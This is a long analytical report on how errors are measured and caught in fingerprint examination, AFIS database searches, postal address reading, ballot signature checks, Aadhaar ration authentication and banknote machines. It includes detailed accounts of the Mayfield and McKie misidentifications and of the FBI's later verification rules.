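The percentages in the third row amount to about 152 prints. Since examiners overlooked a listed source only twice, the source was missing from the list in about 150 cases. Reading the lists more carefully would have identified almost none of the sources. Better software might have found more of them, and so might a second search with different settings, because how an examiner prepares a print affects what the software finds.

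The percentages in CSAFE's own chart do not support its statement that ugly prints were 370% more likely than good ones to lead to incorrect conclusions. Misses were almost twice as common among ugly prints (52.4% compared with 27.8%), while inconclusive answers were 3.7 times as common. More than a quarter of the good prints also ended in a miss.

In the Houston searches, the right person was among the first ten candidates only 41.7% of the time, although the researchers expected 53.4% based on print quality. In NIST's 2026 results, even the weakest of the five programs compared earlier ranked the right person first for 49% of the difficult collection-exercise prints. The comparison is rough because the Houston searches used older software and staff had deliberately distorted some of the prints. It still suggests that an agency should test its installed system instead of relying on a vendor's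 NIST results.

### How far the absence of false associations goes

About 92% of the 376 prints were good enough to search, so Houston ran roughly 346 searches without a false association. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.9%. Dror and Wertheim's examiners, who also did not know they were being tested, accepted the wrong person on about one list in 300, excluding probable slips. The two results are compatible, because at that rate Houston would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors in 346 searches.

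The 346 searches are also weaker evidence than 346 independent trials would be. The programme began with only five sets of registered exemplars, so many of the prints must have come from the same few people. If none of those people had a close non-match in the local database, repeated searches with their prints would show little about the danger of close non-matches.

Most of the results concern preliminary AFIS associations, the centre's term for possible matches that it reports to police as leads. Examiners carry out a full examination only on request. By the end of 2018, they had done so in six planted cases and identified the right person in all six. Examiners who got 39% of such cases wrong would still have a 5% chance of getting six right in a row.

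Houston's examiners missed a much smaller share of true matches than Dror and Wertheim's. If the 41.7% figure applies to all 346 searches, about 144 lists had the right person in the first ten places, and two misses would be a rate of about 1.4%. In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, examiners failed to identify 27% of the true matches. But those examiners had to make a formal identification, while Houston's only had to report a possible match. Dror and Wertheim had also avoided using good latent prints.

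The expected answer in a planted case can be wrong. In one drug test, an analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine when the Quality Division expected only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. A stray print on a card could cause the same problem in a fingerprint test, so a laboratory needs to check how it prepared the test before it records an unexpected answer as an examiner's error.

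Planted cases can also reveal failures that happen before an examiner sees anything. In one drug case, a box on the form was ticked to request a fingerprint search of the packaging as well. A supervisor and an analyst both missed it, and starting the drug analysis ruled out the fingerprint work. The centre then added a third check. A black-box study could not have found this problem, because its participants receive prints that are ready to compare.

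### Fewer planted comparisons since 2018

The programme as a whole is still large. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2025) report that staff had submitted 4,078 planted cases by the programme's tenth anniversary. Staff submitted 350 in 2024, according to the March meeting papers in the center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). But most of this work is in other fields. Blood and urine tests and seized drugs accounted for 228 of the 362 cases submitted in 2025.

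Fingerprint comparison has become a very small part of the programme. The target in 2018 was ten planted comparisons a month, or about 5% of the section's casework. The January papers in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) show nine submitted in all of 2025, with an annual target of zero. The May papers in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) show that examiners completed none in March and April 2026.

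The section now carries out more blind verifications, with 29 submitted in 2025 and two completed in March and April 2026. Hundl and colleagues describe the procedure in the firearms section, where a second examiner studies the same evidence without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusion, but knows that it is a blind verification. The evidence may come from a planted case or a real one. In eight of the first 40 blind verifications there, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to discuss them.

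Comparing two examiners' conclusions in a real case does not establish whether either is right. If the fingerprint section uses real cases for such comparisons, its newer records measure consistency more than accuracy. The board papers for 2025 and 2026 give the number of tests but not their results, so they cannot update the error figures from the earlier study.

In January 2026, the centre's president told the board that AFIS changes and outages might cause difficulties for the fingerprint section that year. Planted prints would be a good way to check whether a changed system misses people the old one would have found.

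Supporters of planted tests also hope to use the results in court. In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court told judges to consider a scientific method's known or potential error rate, and *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that Houston's programme will eventually produce an error rate for each field. To show that examiners falsely identify someone in fewer than one case in 1,000, the centre would need about 3,000 planted cases without an error. That would take 25 years at the 2018 target and more than 300 years at the 2025 rate.

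Several laboratories could reach 3,000 sooner by pooling their results, if they used similar prints and counted outcomes in the same way. Shared tests could also answer the objection that Houston's Quality Division, though separate from the examiners, belongs to the laboratory whose work it is judging. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended that people with no stake in the results should run or oversee such studies.

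### A year of casework searches

*Latent print comparison and examiner conclusions* (Gardner, Kelley and Neuman, 2021) analysed the centre's ordinary casework, covering every fingerprint comparison case reported in 2018. The centre's 17 examiners assessed at least 20,494 prints from 2,975 cases and judged 44.8% of them good enough to search.

CSAFE's *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* says that examiners entered 11,812 prints into AFIS and that 2,429 of them, or 20.7%, led to a possible association. But 44.8% of 20,494 is only about 9,180 prints. The 11,812 must therefore be searches, as CSAFE calls them in its news report on the study, with some prints going through more than one database. The success rate depends on which total one uses:

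| Denominator | Number | Share with a possible association |
|---|---|---|
| All prints examined | 20,494 | 12% |
| Prints good enough to search | About 9,180 | 26% |
| Searches | 11,812 | 21% |

The first two percentages are based on the assumption that no print produced more than one association. This is reasonable because examiners searched the county database first, and went on to the state and then the federal database only if they had found nothing.

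That order also affects the comparison between databases. Searches of the county and federal systems were nearly five times as likely to produce an association as searches of the state system. CSAFE attributes the difference to the software, but the state system received only prints that the county system had already failed to match. Suppose two identical programs search identical databases, and each can match 200 of 1,000 prints. The first will succeed in 20% of its searches, while the second will succeed in none because it receives only the 800 prints that the first couldn't match.

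This cannot be the whole explanation, because the federal system received prints that had failed twice and still did about as well as the county system. The federal system may have better software, or its database may include more of the people who left those prints. The types of crime also differed, since examiners normally searched prints from property crimes only in the county database. To compare the programs fairly, the centre would have to search the same prints in all three systems and know whether each print's source was in each database.

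Examiners' results varied too. One reported a possible association in 13.3% of searches and another in 27.1%. Examiners averaged about 700 searches each, so an examiner's rate would seldom differ from the average rate by more than three percentage points through chance alone. The examiners must have differed in their cases, in the prints they chose to search or in how readily they reported an association.

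An examiner with a lower success rate can produce more leads. Suppose that two examiners each receive 1,000 similar prints. One searches only the best 300 and reports associations for 27%, or 81 prints. The other searches 700 and reports associations for 13.3%, or 93 prints, which gives the police 12 more leads. Ranking examiners by success rate would encourage them to discard difficult prints that might have solved a case.

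The error rate for these searches is unknown, and the planted tests cannot be used to estimate it. Examiners judged 92% of the planted prints good enough for AFIS, compared with 45% of the prints in casework. Part of the gap exists because the study of planted prints left out images that examiners had not labelled as latent prints. The rest suggests that staff who press their fingers on a clean surface leave better prints than most of those found at crime scenes.

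### Errors that nobody notices

When a search finds nobody, the records do not show whether the person was absent from the database, the software failed to list them or the examiner rejected them. Later events occasionally help to show which happened. Houston records a "reverse hit" when an unmatched print later matches someone newly added to the database, which usually means that the earlier search could not have succeeded. If the person was already in the database, the file contains no reason to check again.

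A false identification has a better chance of coming to light, because a second examiner may disagree or the suspect may have an alibi. Still, a laboratory can record only the errors that somebody notices. If it makes *E* errors and notices a share *d* of them, the number in its records is:

*E* × *d*

Suppose that one laboratory makes 10 false identifications in a year and notices 8, while another makes 20 and notices 4. The second laboratory records fewer errors even though it makes twice as many. If it then introduced a stricter check and noticed 12 of its 20 errors, its recorded total would triple although its examiners were no less accurate. A rise in reported errors after a change in oversight may therefore reflect better detection.

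A laboratory could estimate *d* by planting errors for its second examiners to find. If they caught 30 of 50 planted errors, *d* would be about 60%, and 12 real errors in the records would suggest about 20 in total. That total would be too low if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. This is likely if staff invent them, since the most dangerous mistakes look right to a competent examiner.

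### Letters that machines cannot read

Postal records are an especially good measure of how often machines need help. In 1997, the US Postal Service's computers could sort only 2% of hand-addressed mail. By 1999 they could sort about 53%, according to Mayer in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*, and the goal for 2001 was 80%. The 2% is much lower than the 35% that machine readers resolved in 1996, probably because the 35% included printed addresses.

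The Postal Service's 1999 upgrade contract, worth up to $153.8 million, offered incentives for reading more than 75% of handwritten mail and for reducing errors.

As the machines improved, the Postal Service closed most of its keying centres. It once had 55, with about 32,000 operators. By 2022 only the Remote Encoding Center in Salt Lake City remained, with about 870 operators, according to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. The centre received an average of 3 million images a day, down from 4.7 million the year before. The magazine credits better computers for the fall, though a decline in mail could explain some of it.

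The share of letters referred to the centre is harder to establish, because the 3 million images came from the whole country and the magazine does not give the number of letters that the machines read. A manager at a distribution centre in Utah said that its machines handled around 3 million letters a day and could not read the addresses on about 75,000 of them, or 2.5%, according to Postal Times' *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting, this facility comes to the rescue*. This figure is not comparable with the 47% of handwritten mail that machines failed to sort in 1999, because most of the plant's letters probably have printed addresses.

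Operators in Salt Lake City process an average of 879 images an hour, or one every 4.1 seconds. Their managers test them twice a week on speed and accuracy. The Postal Record reports the speed but not the error rate. The centre's manager said that the machines now take the easier mail and leave operators the images that need more time. An operator's error rate could therefore rise as the machines improve, even if the operator is as skilled as before.

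Some addresses are legible but have parts in the wrong order or running on to the wrong line, and a few lack essential information. One envelope was addressed to a yellow house opposite a petrol station and next to a drugstore. The operator could not give a street address but used the postcode to send the letter to the local post office, where someone might recognise the house. If the only options had been to enter a complete address or reject the letter, the operator would have had to guess the address or send the letter back.

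Wrongly sorted letters are harder to count than letters the machine refers to a person. If a machine reads "17 Oak Street" as "11 Oak Street" and that address exists, the letter may arrive at the wrong house without any record of a mistake. The carrier may notice the name, or the resident may hand the letter back, but neither will necessarily report that the machine misread the address.

The Postal Service could measure operators' errors by having a second person key a sample of images without seeing the first answer. At the average speed, rekeying 1% of the 3 million daily images would take about 34 hours of work a day. Checking a similar sample of letters that the machines had accepted would be even more useful, because operators normally don't see those. A third reader would have to settle disagreements, as in the postal test decks.

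### Signatures on ballot envelopes

An election office can also let software accept signatures that match closely and refer the rest to officials, but its mistakes are harder to correct. In many American states, a voter whose signature the officials reject can "cure" the ballot by confirming their identity before a deadline.

An election office can choose a threshold by running the software on envelopes from earlier elections and counting how many signatures it would accept that officials had rejected. This shows how closely the software agrees with officials, but not how often either is right, because nobody knows for certain who signed most of the envelopes. If officials were too strict with shaky signatures, a threshold set this way could make the software too strict as well. A test with known genuine signatures and deliberate imitations would avoid this problem.

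A hypothetical county with 100,000 envelopes shows what election records can reveal.

| Stage | Envelopes |
|---|---|
| Software accepts without human review | 40,000 |
| Officials review and accept | 58,800 |
| Officials reject at first | 1,200 |
| Voters later cure | 700 |
| Still rejected at the end | 500 |

The county could correctly report a rejection rate of 1.2% before cures, 0.5% after cures, or 2% among the signatures officials reviewed. Comparing counties is meaningless unless they use the same measure.

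If every cure came from the real voter, at least 700 of the 1,200 rejections were wrong. The other 500 could include forgeries, but also genuine signatures from voters who never received the notice or could not reply in time. The number of false rejections is therefore between 700 and 1,200. The table does not include the number of forged signatures that the software or the officials accepted. The county would usually learn of an accepted forgery only if the real voter complained or also tried to vote.

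Cures can also widen the relative difference between groups. Suppose officials reject 3% of young voters' signatures and 1% of older voters'. If 40% of those young voters and 70% of those older voters cure their ballots, the final rejection rates are 1.8% and 0.3%, and the ratio between them rises from three to six. A county that published only its initial rejections would understate this difference. Young voters might have fewer signatures on file, and people who have recently moved might miss the notice.

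Interpreting a change between two elections, such as 2024 and 2026, requires the same care. Presidential elections attract more occasional voters than midterms, and the software's threshold or the deadline for voters to fix signature problems may also have changed. To separate these causes, a county would need to publish results for each stage of the process by age group and by the number of signatures on file. It could also have officials review a random sample of the signatures that the software accepted, without telling them which signatures it had accepted.

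### Fingerprint checks for food rations

In India's Aadhaar system, a false refusal can deny food to someone who needs it. Aadhaar gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. At many shops that distribute subsidised grain, a member of the household states who they are and places a finger on a scanner. The system compares the print with that person's record instead of searching the whole database, so the main risk to an honest claimant is that the system fails to recognise them.

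The failure rate for scans does not show how many people are unable to get a successful scan. Suppose that 1,000 claimants visit a group of shops in a month and that the first scan fails for 100 of them. If every scan had an independent 10% chance of failure, only about one claimant would still fail after three attempts. But if 30 of the claimants have fingers too worn by manual work or age to scan, those 30 will fail however often they try, and the same 30 people will probably fail again every month.

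Claimants may have other options, such as another finger, another member of the household, an iris scan or a code sent to a mobile phone. Some shops can record the claim by hand. A code is useless without a phone signal or an up-to-date number, and recording a claim by hand depends on a shopkeeper who knows the rule and is willing to use it. Options that rely on the same network connection will all fail if it goes down.

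The dispute over how many people Aadhaar has wrongly refused is largely about what to count. Officials can fairly say that a failed scan does not mean a refused ration, because the claimant may succeed at the next attempt or through a fallback. Critics also have a fair point that transaction records leave out people whom a shopkeeper sent away before scanning a finger, and those who have stopped coming. Counting failed scans would therefore overstate the number of people refused, and counting only formally rejected claims would understate it.

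The number of claims could fall because the checks have stopped people from collecting rations in the names of the dead or of invented households, or because they have shut out people with a right to food. The system's records look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, officials or independent researchers would have to visit a random sample of households that had stopped collecting rations and ask why.

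## Investigations of wrong identifications and other failures

An investigation can show how a failure happened, while operating records show only how many there were. Investigators can interview the people involved, re-examine the prints and read the emails that staff sent at the time. One of the most detailed investigations of a fingerprint error concerns Brandon Mayfield, the Oregon lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, interviewed about 70 people and consulted three outside fingerprint examiners for its 2006 report. It also had known fingerprints from the man who left the print that the FBI had attributed to Mayfield. Investigators of such errors often lack this evidence.

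### From a search to an arrest

The bombs killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. The same day, Spanish police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. Two of the fingerprints on the bag were good enough to identify someone. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Interpol passed images of these two and 12 other latent prints to the FBI.

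Terry Green, a supervisor at the FBI Laboratory, marked seven minutiae on one of the prints from the bag and searched for it in three databases. The FBI's system held the prints of more than 47 million people and returned up to 20 candidates from each database. Green thought the fourth candidate from the criminal file might be a match. After a detailed comparison, he reported an identification and, as was normal in his laboratory, did not compare the remaining candidates. Comparing them would not have revealed the right person, who was not in the database.

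The candidate list gave only an FBI number. Green then looked up the record and found that the print belonged to Mayfield, whom police had arrested as a teenager on a charge that did not lead to a conviction.

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify the identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey knew Green's conclusion. He waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints before confirming the identification on 19 March. Wieners agreed with both men without making a complete examination of his own, although he was worried about the upper left part of the latent print, which did not match Mayfield's finger. Green attributed this part to a separate touch, either by someone else or by a part of Mayfield's finger that the inked prints did not show.

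Two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences and said they did not have time to finish. One did not believe that the upper left part was a separate touch, and thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. The laboratory issued its report on 20 March.

FBI agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They found no evidence that he had travelled to Spain or helped the bombers. One agent remarked that if he was guilty, he was "one cool customer". By late April, the FBI's main theories were that Mayfield had travelled under a false name or had touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain. The lack of other evidence was a reason to doubt the identification, but the agents mostly tried to explain how his fingerprint could have reached Madrid.

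### The Spanish police disagree

On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI was unsure what this meant, because the Spanish laboratory used "negative" for any comparison that did not end in an identification, including those the FBI would call inconclusive. The FBI Laboratory had not asked the Spanish police for their reasons when it told colleagues two days later that it was absolutely confident of the match.

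Wieners went to Madrid on 21 April to explain the identification. The Spanish examiners had found eight similarities but also several differences, including in the upper left part. Wieners and an FBI colleague left the meeting expecting the Spanish to agree with them eventually. Spanish officials later said that none of them had agreed and that they had promised only to look again.

The FBI had planned to ask Mayfield for an interview about a month later, but reporters started asking about an American suspect. On 6 May, agents arrested him as a material witness, a person a court can detain if it might otherwise lose their testimony. The affidavit described the fingerprint match as a "100% identification".

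Mayfield's lawyers asked for an independent opinion and chose Kenneth Moses, one of three experts the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched it to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. They had found documents with his name after suspects blew themselves up in an apartment, and they had his fingerprints on file because of an immigration offence.

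The judge released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, after two weeks in jail, although a prosecutor told the court that the government still believed the print was his. Some FBI examiners thought the print was Mayfield's, others thought it was Daoud's, and a third group suspected that it combined touches by both men. On 24 May, the laboratory withdrew its identification and declared the latent print to be of no value, so it did not have to choose among these explanations. It did not conclude that the print was Daoud's until mid-June, after another visit to Madrid.

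### Real and imagined similarities

Investigators could use Daoud's exemplar to check which of the features the FBI had used were on the finger that left the print. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reports the results in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*.

| What the FBI relied on | What Daoud's exemplar showed |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 15 minutiae on Green's chart | Minutiae in similar positions, with consistent numbers of ridges between them |
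| The other 5 minutiae on the chart | No such features |
| Changes to 5 of the 7 minutiae marked for the search | Green's original reading was right for 4 of the 5 |
| 7 pores, dots and other tiny details | No corresponding details |
| A separate touch in the upper left part | Ridges that fitted this part as well |

The error began with a real resemblance. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how often ten minutiae on different people's fingers line up in this way, but anecdotal reports had described no more than eight or nine. Some similarity was to be expected, since the software had searched millions of prints for those most like the seven points Green had marked. But in several places, a ridge that ended on one man's finger forked on the other's, and the latent print was too unclear to show whether the ridge ended or forked.

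Green then started to find features in the latent print that he had seen in Mayfield's exemplar. He had marked seven minutiae for the search before seeing Mayfield's print. Afterwards, he changed three of them from forks to ridge endings and one from an ending to a fork, and moved another ending by one ridge. All five changes made the latent print look more like Mayfield's. Green told investigators that he normally ignored his search markings when he began a comparison. Ignoring them defeats the main purpose of analysing the latent print first. Because the FBI didn't require a written record of the analysis, a reviewer would have struggled to notice the changes.

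The tiny details were even less reliable. Wieners had found one pair of dots between the ridges very persuasive, but the dots, which appeared in a rolled print from Mayfield's army service, were missing from a flat impression taken the same day and from the prints taken at his arrest. The examiners could therefore have discovered the problem without Daoud's exemplar. They had also counted small shapes that seemed to match while dismissing many others that did not.

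Under the FBI's "one discrepancy rule", a single difference rules out an identification unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. Green and Wieners had an explanation for each difference. The Inspector General considered the explanations plausible individually but thought the identification needed too many of them. If an identification depends on four explanations, for example, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 66%. An examiner who considers the explanations one at a time may not notice this.

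### Why other experts agreed

Investigators disagreed about why Massey, Wieners and Moses all accepted Green's conclusion. In June 2004, the FBI brought in an international panel of seven fingerprint experts for two days. Several thought that knowing the first conclusion had "tainted" Massey's and Wieners's examinations. They also blamed the pressure of a terrorism case and too much faith in the database search.

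The Inspector General had more time and evidence, and did not find enough support for any of these explanations. Massey had refused an interview and left no notes, but colleagues said he would not let another examiner's conclusion influence him. He also did not depend on Green for work or promotion. Green had searched for at least seven other prints from the Spanish case without identifying anyone, so neither the software nor the pressure of the case had led him to accept every promising candidate. Mayfield was also fourth on the list, which makes it less likely that Green deferred to the software's ranking.

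The argument about verification relied heavily on Moses, who did not work for the FBI but reached the same wrong conclusion. His error is good evidence that reluctance to contradict a colleague was not the only cause. It is weaker evidence about the effect of knowing the first answer, because Moses appears to have known it too. He later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review.

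However, the Spanish examiners knew the FBI's conclusion and still disagreed. Most likely, the resemblance between the prints made the identification believable, and trust in the earlier examiners made the differences easier to dismiss. The investigation can't show how much each contributed, because it had no group of examiners who had compared the two prints without knowing that the FBI had already identified Mayfield.

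In the FBI-Noblis tests, no examiner repeated another's false identification, but the tests could not rule out that a few pairs of prints would mislead many examiners. The latent print from Madrid and Mayfield's exemplar may be such a pair. If so, a second examiner doing blind verification might have made the same mistake.

The FBI could not tell from its own records whether verification was working. Wieners had not had to settle any disagreements between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that the first examiners were careful or that the verifiers missed errors. Planting errors for the verifiers to find would have helped the FBI tell which.

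Requiring a minimum number of matching minutiae might not have prevented the error. Green had charted 15, and some countries, including Spain, require only 12. One expert told investigators that a 12-point rule would have worked if the FBI had applied it properly, because fewer than 12 points actually agreed. But an examiner who unknowingly takes features from the exemplar can reach any minimum while believing he has followed the rule.

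### Why the FBI did not correct the error sooner

After the Spanish report of 13 April, Green and Wieners looked at the prints again and reached the same conclusion as before. The Inspector General said the laboratory should have found out exactly why the Spanish disagreed and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. In the FBI-Noblis retest, examiners repeated none of their false identifications, but they had not been defending them to another police force.

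When Green and Massey made and verified the identification, they did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim. They learned this later, and also that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The Inspector General concluded that these facts probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider, although the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence were more important. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had lacked such connections.

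The FBI's first public explanations were also wrong. It blamed a poor digital image and said that its examiners had not seen the original bag. The laboratory director told congressional committees that examiners had seen a better image of the latent print in Madrid, when they had brought back a better copy of Daoud's exemplar. The Inspector General found that neither image quality nor the lack of access to the bag had caused the error. If the FBI had accepted its own explanation, it might have asked for better photographs and left its comparison methods unchanged.

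### Shirley McKie and the Scottish inquiry

The case of Shirley McKie, a Scottish detective, shows that examiners can make a false identification without a long list of candidates from a database. In 1997, fingerprint examiners at the Scottish Criminal Record Office attributed a thumbprint from the home of Marion Ross, a murder victim, to McKie, who insisted that it was not hers. According to *Scotland* (2011), a press report on the case, prosecutors tried her for perjury, the court cleared her, and she received £750,000 in an out-of-court settlement in 2006.

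The Scottish government's public inquiry took much longer than the American investigation. Access to Law's *Fingerprint Inquiry* dates the announcement to March 2008 and the report to December 2011. The chairman, a retired appeal judge named Sir Anthony Campbell, heard 64 witnesses over 57 days, according to a news report preserved by News Sniffer. He found no evidence that McKie had entered the house. He concluded that the examiners had made a human error, that their opinions were genuine, and that there was no conspiracy against her. He also found that they had misidentified a second print, relating to Ross.

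Two false identifications in the same case would be an unlikely coincidence if such errors are rare and independent. A shared cause, such as a weakness in how the office worked, is more plausible. According to the Open University, the inquiry blamed inadequate procedures as well as human error, but found no weakness in the theory of fingerprint identification.

The inquiry concluded that the police had taken all reasonable steps to confirm the identification with the record office. That conclusion probably reflects what people considered reasonable at the time more than how useful the check was. Asking the office to confirm its own conclusion has the same limitation as asking Green and Wieners to reconsider theirs.

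Campbell also said that courts should treat fingerprint evidence as opinion, not fact. McKie's trial shows why this matters. A person who denies leaving a print must be mistaken or lying if the identification is a fact, but if it is an opinion, the denial is a reason to ask how the examiners reached their conclusion. The Forensic Institute's *Comment on the Scottish Fingerprint Inquiry* adds that an honest error is still an error, and that experts should record and disclose the basis of their opinions so that the defence can assess them.

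The FBI withdrew its identification of Mayfield about nine weeks after verifying it, whereas McKie waited about 14 years for the inquiry's finding. One reason for the difference is that the Spanish police identified Daoud as the person who had left the print. Their earlier objections had not changed the FBI's position. If Daoud had not committed an immigration offence, the two laboratories might have kept disagreeing while Mayfield remained in custody.

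### What a few known errors say about the rest

Lana Canen's false identification took even longer to correct than Mayfield's. An Indiana court convicted her of felony murder in 2005, and a state court overturned the conviction more than seven years later. LLRX's *Fingerprint Forensics* (2017) quotes a federal appeal court's account of the case. The detective who had identified her as the source of a latent print withdrew his testimony and admitted he was wrong. He had been trained to compare only exemplars, which are much clearer than most latent prints.

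A foreign laboratory's disagreement helped clear Mayfield, and the detective's admission helped clear Canen. Innocent people without such help might never clear their names, so investigated errors are a poor guide to how often examiners make mistakes.

Investigations of wrong identifications may indicate where mistakes are most likely. Ken Smith, a member of the FBI's international panel, had spent 14 years on the board that investigated errors by certified American examiners. He told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. This supports the warning about close non-matches in such searches, but the size of the extra risk depends on what share of all identifications came from searches.

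Suppose 29 of 30 errors came from searches. If half of all identifications came from searches, those identifications were 29 times as likely to be wrong as the others. If nine in ten came from searches, they were only about three times as likely to be wrong. Both ratios would cover only the errors that reached the board.

Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* also addresses the old claim that every fingerprint is unique. Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were different, but Mayfield was still wrongly identified. A court has more need to know how often two people's prints are similar enough for an expert to confuse them. The Madrid case proves that this can happen, but a single case cannot show how often it does.

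After the error, the FBI reviewed some of its earlier identifications, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*. The FBI examined database identifications from digital images and the cases of prisoners facing execution. It was sensible to look for dangerous errors there, but a review of selected cases does not give an error rate for all casework. To estimate how often a second examiner would dispute an identification, the FBI would have to draw a random sample and have examiners repeat the comparisons without knowing the original results.

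### Tracing a banknote machine's mistake

Investigators can repeat a banknote machine's decision. If a deposit machine accepts a counterfeit and the bank later recovers the note, a technician can feed it into the same machine again, first with the software that was running at the time and then with the latest version. If only the latest version rejects the note, updating the software sooner would have prevented the mistake.

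If both versions accept it, the technician can compare the sensor readings with those from genuine notes. If they differ noticeably, the stored pattern may allow too much variation. The manufacturer can narrow the accepted range, but the machine may then refuse more worn notes. If the readings match, the technician should try another machine of the same model, in case the first has a dirty or faulty sensor. If a clean machine gives the same readings, its sensors cannot distinguish this counterfeit from a genuine note, and new software alone will not solve the problem.

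The same approach works when machines reject genuine notes from a new series. A machine without a stored pattern for the new design will reject every new note, whatever its condition, but still accept the old series. Other machines with the same software will do the same. A dirty sensor is more likely to affect both series, and only in one machine. If machines accept crisp new notes but reject slightly worn ones, the manufacturer may have based the stored pattern on too few used notes.

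Refusals are easier to count than accepted counterfeits. A bank can compare how many notes its machines refused before and after the new series appeared. But if a cash recycler has accepted a counterfeit, its log lists the note as genuine, and the machine may already have paid it out to another customer.

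## Oversight rules and the evidence for them

Institutions learn of few of their errors, so they try to prevent them with rules about who must check a result and what the checker may know beforehand. Fingerprint laboratories have detailed rules for this, and the FBI rewrote its own after the Mayfield case.

### The FBI's precautions in database searches

With the FBI's current search program, examiners compare fewer candidates per search, which gives them fewer chances to accept a close non-match. *Next Generation Identification system* also reports that the first candidate was the true source in 99.3% of trials where its score was at least 1,200 points above the second candidate's. Tom, Knorr and Davis, who wrote the study, suggest that laboratories could use this gap for extra quality checks, but they do not describe it as an existing rule.

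A laboratory could, for example, have an additional examiner check every identification where the candidate did not score well above the others on the search list. Mayfield ranked fourth on his list, so this rule would have covered his case.

In casework, a large gap may point to the right person less than 99.3% of the time, because the right person is often missing from the database. Suppose a test has 1,000 searches and the right person is in the database for 900 of them. If 60% of those 900 searches put the right person first with a large gap, and 4 of the other 100 put a stranger first with a large gap, then 540 of the 544 large gaps (99.3%) point to the right person. If the right person is in the database for only 250 of 1,000 casework searches, the same rates produce 150 large gaps that point to the right person and 30 that point to a stranger, and the figure falls to 83%.

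Other FBI precautions apply once an examiner has found a promising candidate. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* describes the rules as of 2011. An examiner who attributes a difference between two prints to distortion must find physical evidence of the distortion, such as misaligned or unusually thick ridges, and must be as confident in that explanation as an identification would require.

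This rule addresses the "separate touch" theory that FBI examiners used to dismiss part of the Madrid print. It sets a standard for each explanation but does not limit how many an identification may need, so small doubts can still add up.

The FBI also restricts the use of pores and other tiny details, because its research found that their appearance varies with pressure even in prints taken under controlled conditions. If such details helped make a latent print usable but are unclear in the exemplar, the examiner must check every other exemplar on file from that person. This check could have revealed that the pair of dots in one of Mayfield's prints was missing from others.

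In one change that made the rules less strict, the FBI dropped its "one discrepancy rule". Examiners now need "sufficient" disagreement between prints to exclude a person. The old rule could cause false exclusions when an examiner could not tell where a difference came from. The new one leaves more to the examiner's judgment, which had failed in the Mayfield case.

The FBI looked for similar errors in identifications from June 1999 to September 2004 in which a database search had linked a suspect to a single print. It found 205 such identifications and set aside 31 that had already been blindly verified or came from cases with several identifications. Examiners who did not know the original results confirmed the other 174. By the 3/n rule, a second examiner might still dispute up to 1.7% of such identifications. The result is reassuring about the FBI's earlier work, but it is not evidence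 for the new rules, because nearly all of these identifications predate them.

### A second examiner who does not know the answer

In an ordinary FBI verification, a supervisor chooses a second examiner, who receives the first examiner's notes and clean photographs of the prints. The second examiner therefore knows the conclusion and which finger to look at. The FBI requires this check for every identification but makes it optional for exclusions and inconclusive results.

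The FBI now also requires blind verification of "single conclusions", cases in which examiners have reached a conclusion (identification, exclusion or inconclusive) on only one latent print. A false identification is especially dangerous in these cases because no other print can contradict it. Single identifications receive both kinds of check.

Supervisors choose the blind verifier from a different team and supply photographs instead of AFIS screen images, which would reveal that the software had proposed the candidate. Because single exclusions and inconclusive results go through the same process, the verifier cannot assume that a colleague has made an identification. Examiners told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI had considered adding decoy prints to the verifiers' packages but found them difficult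 and slow to prepare.

The Dutch police use more examiners but conceal less information from them. Gibb and Riemen describe a workflow in which one examiner starts the search and another reviews the candidates. If the reviewer finds a hit, two more examiners compare the prints without seeing each other's work. But they receive only hits, so both know that a colleague has already chosen the exemplar as a match. Including occasional non-matching pairs would give them a reason to doubt their colleague's choice.

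If the two disagree, three more examiners can study and discuss the prints, bringing the total to as many as eight. If these three cannot agree, the most cautious opinion prevails. The police often skip this stage because other prints have already identified the same person.

Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that laboratories should stop using verifiers who know the first result, because this tends to reinforce errors while appearing to confirm the conclusion. They cite a firearms study in which the odds of a verifier disagreeing with the first examiner were five times higher when the verifier didn't know the first result. If 2% of informed verifiers disagreed, about 9% of uninformed ones would.

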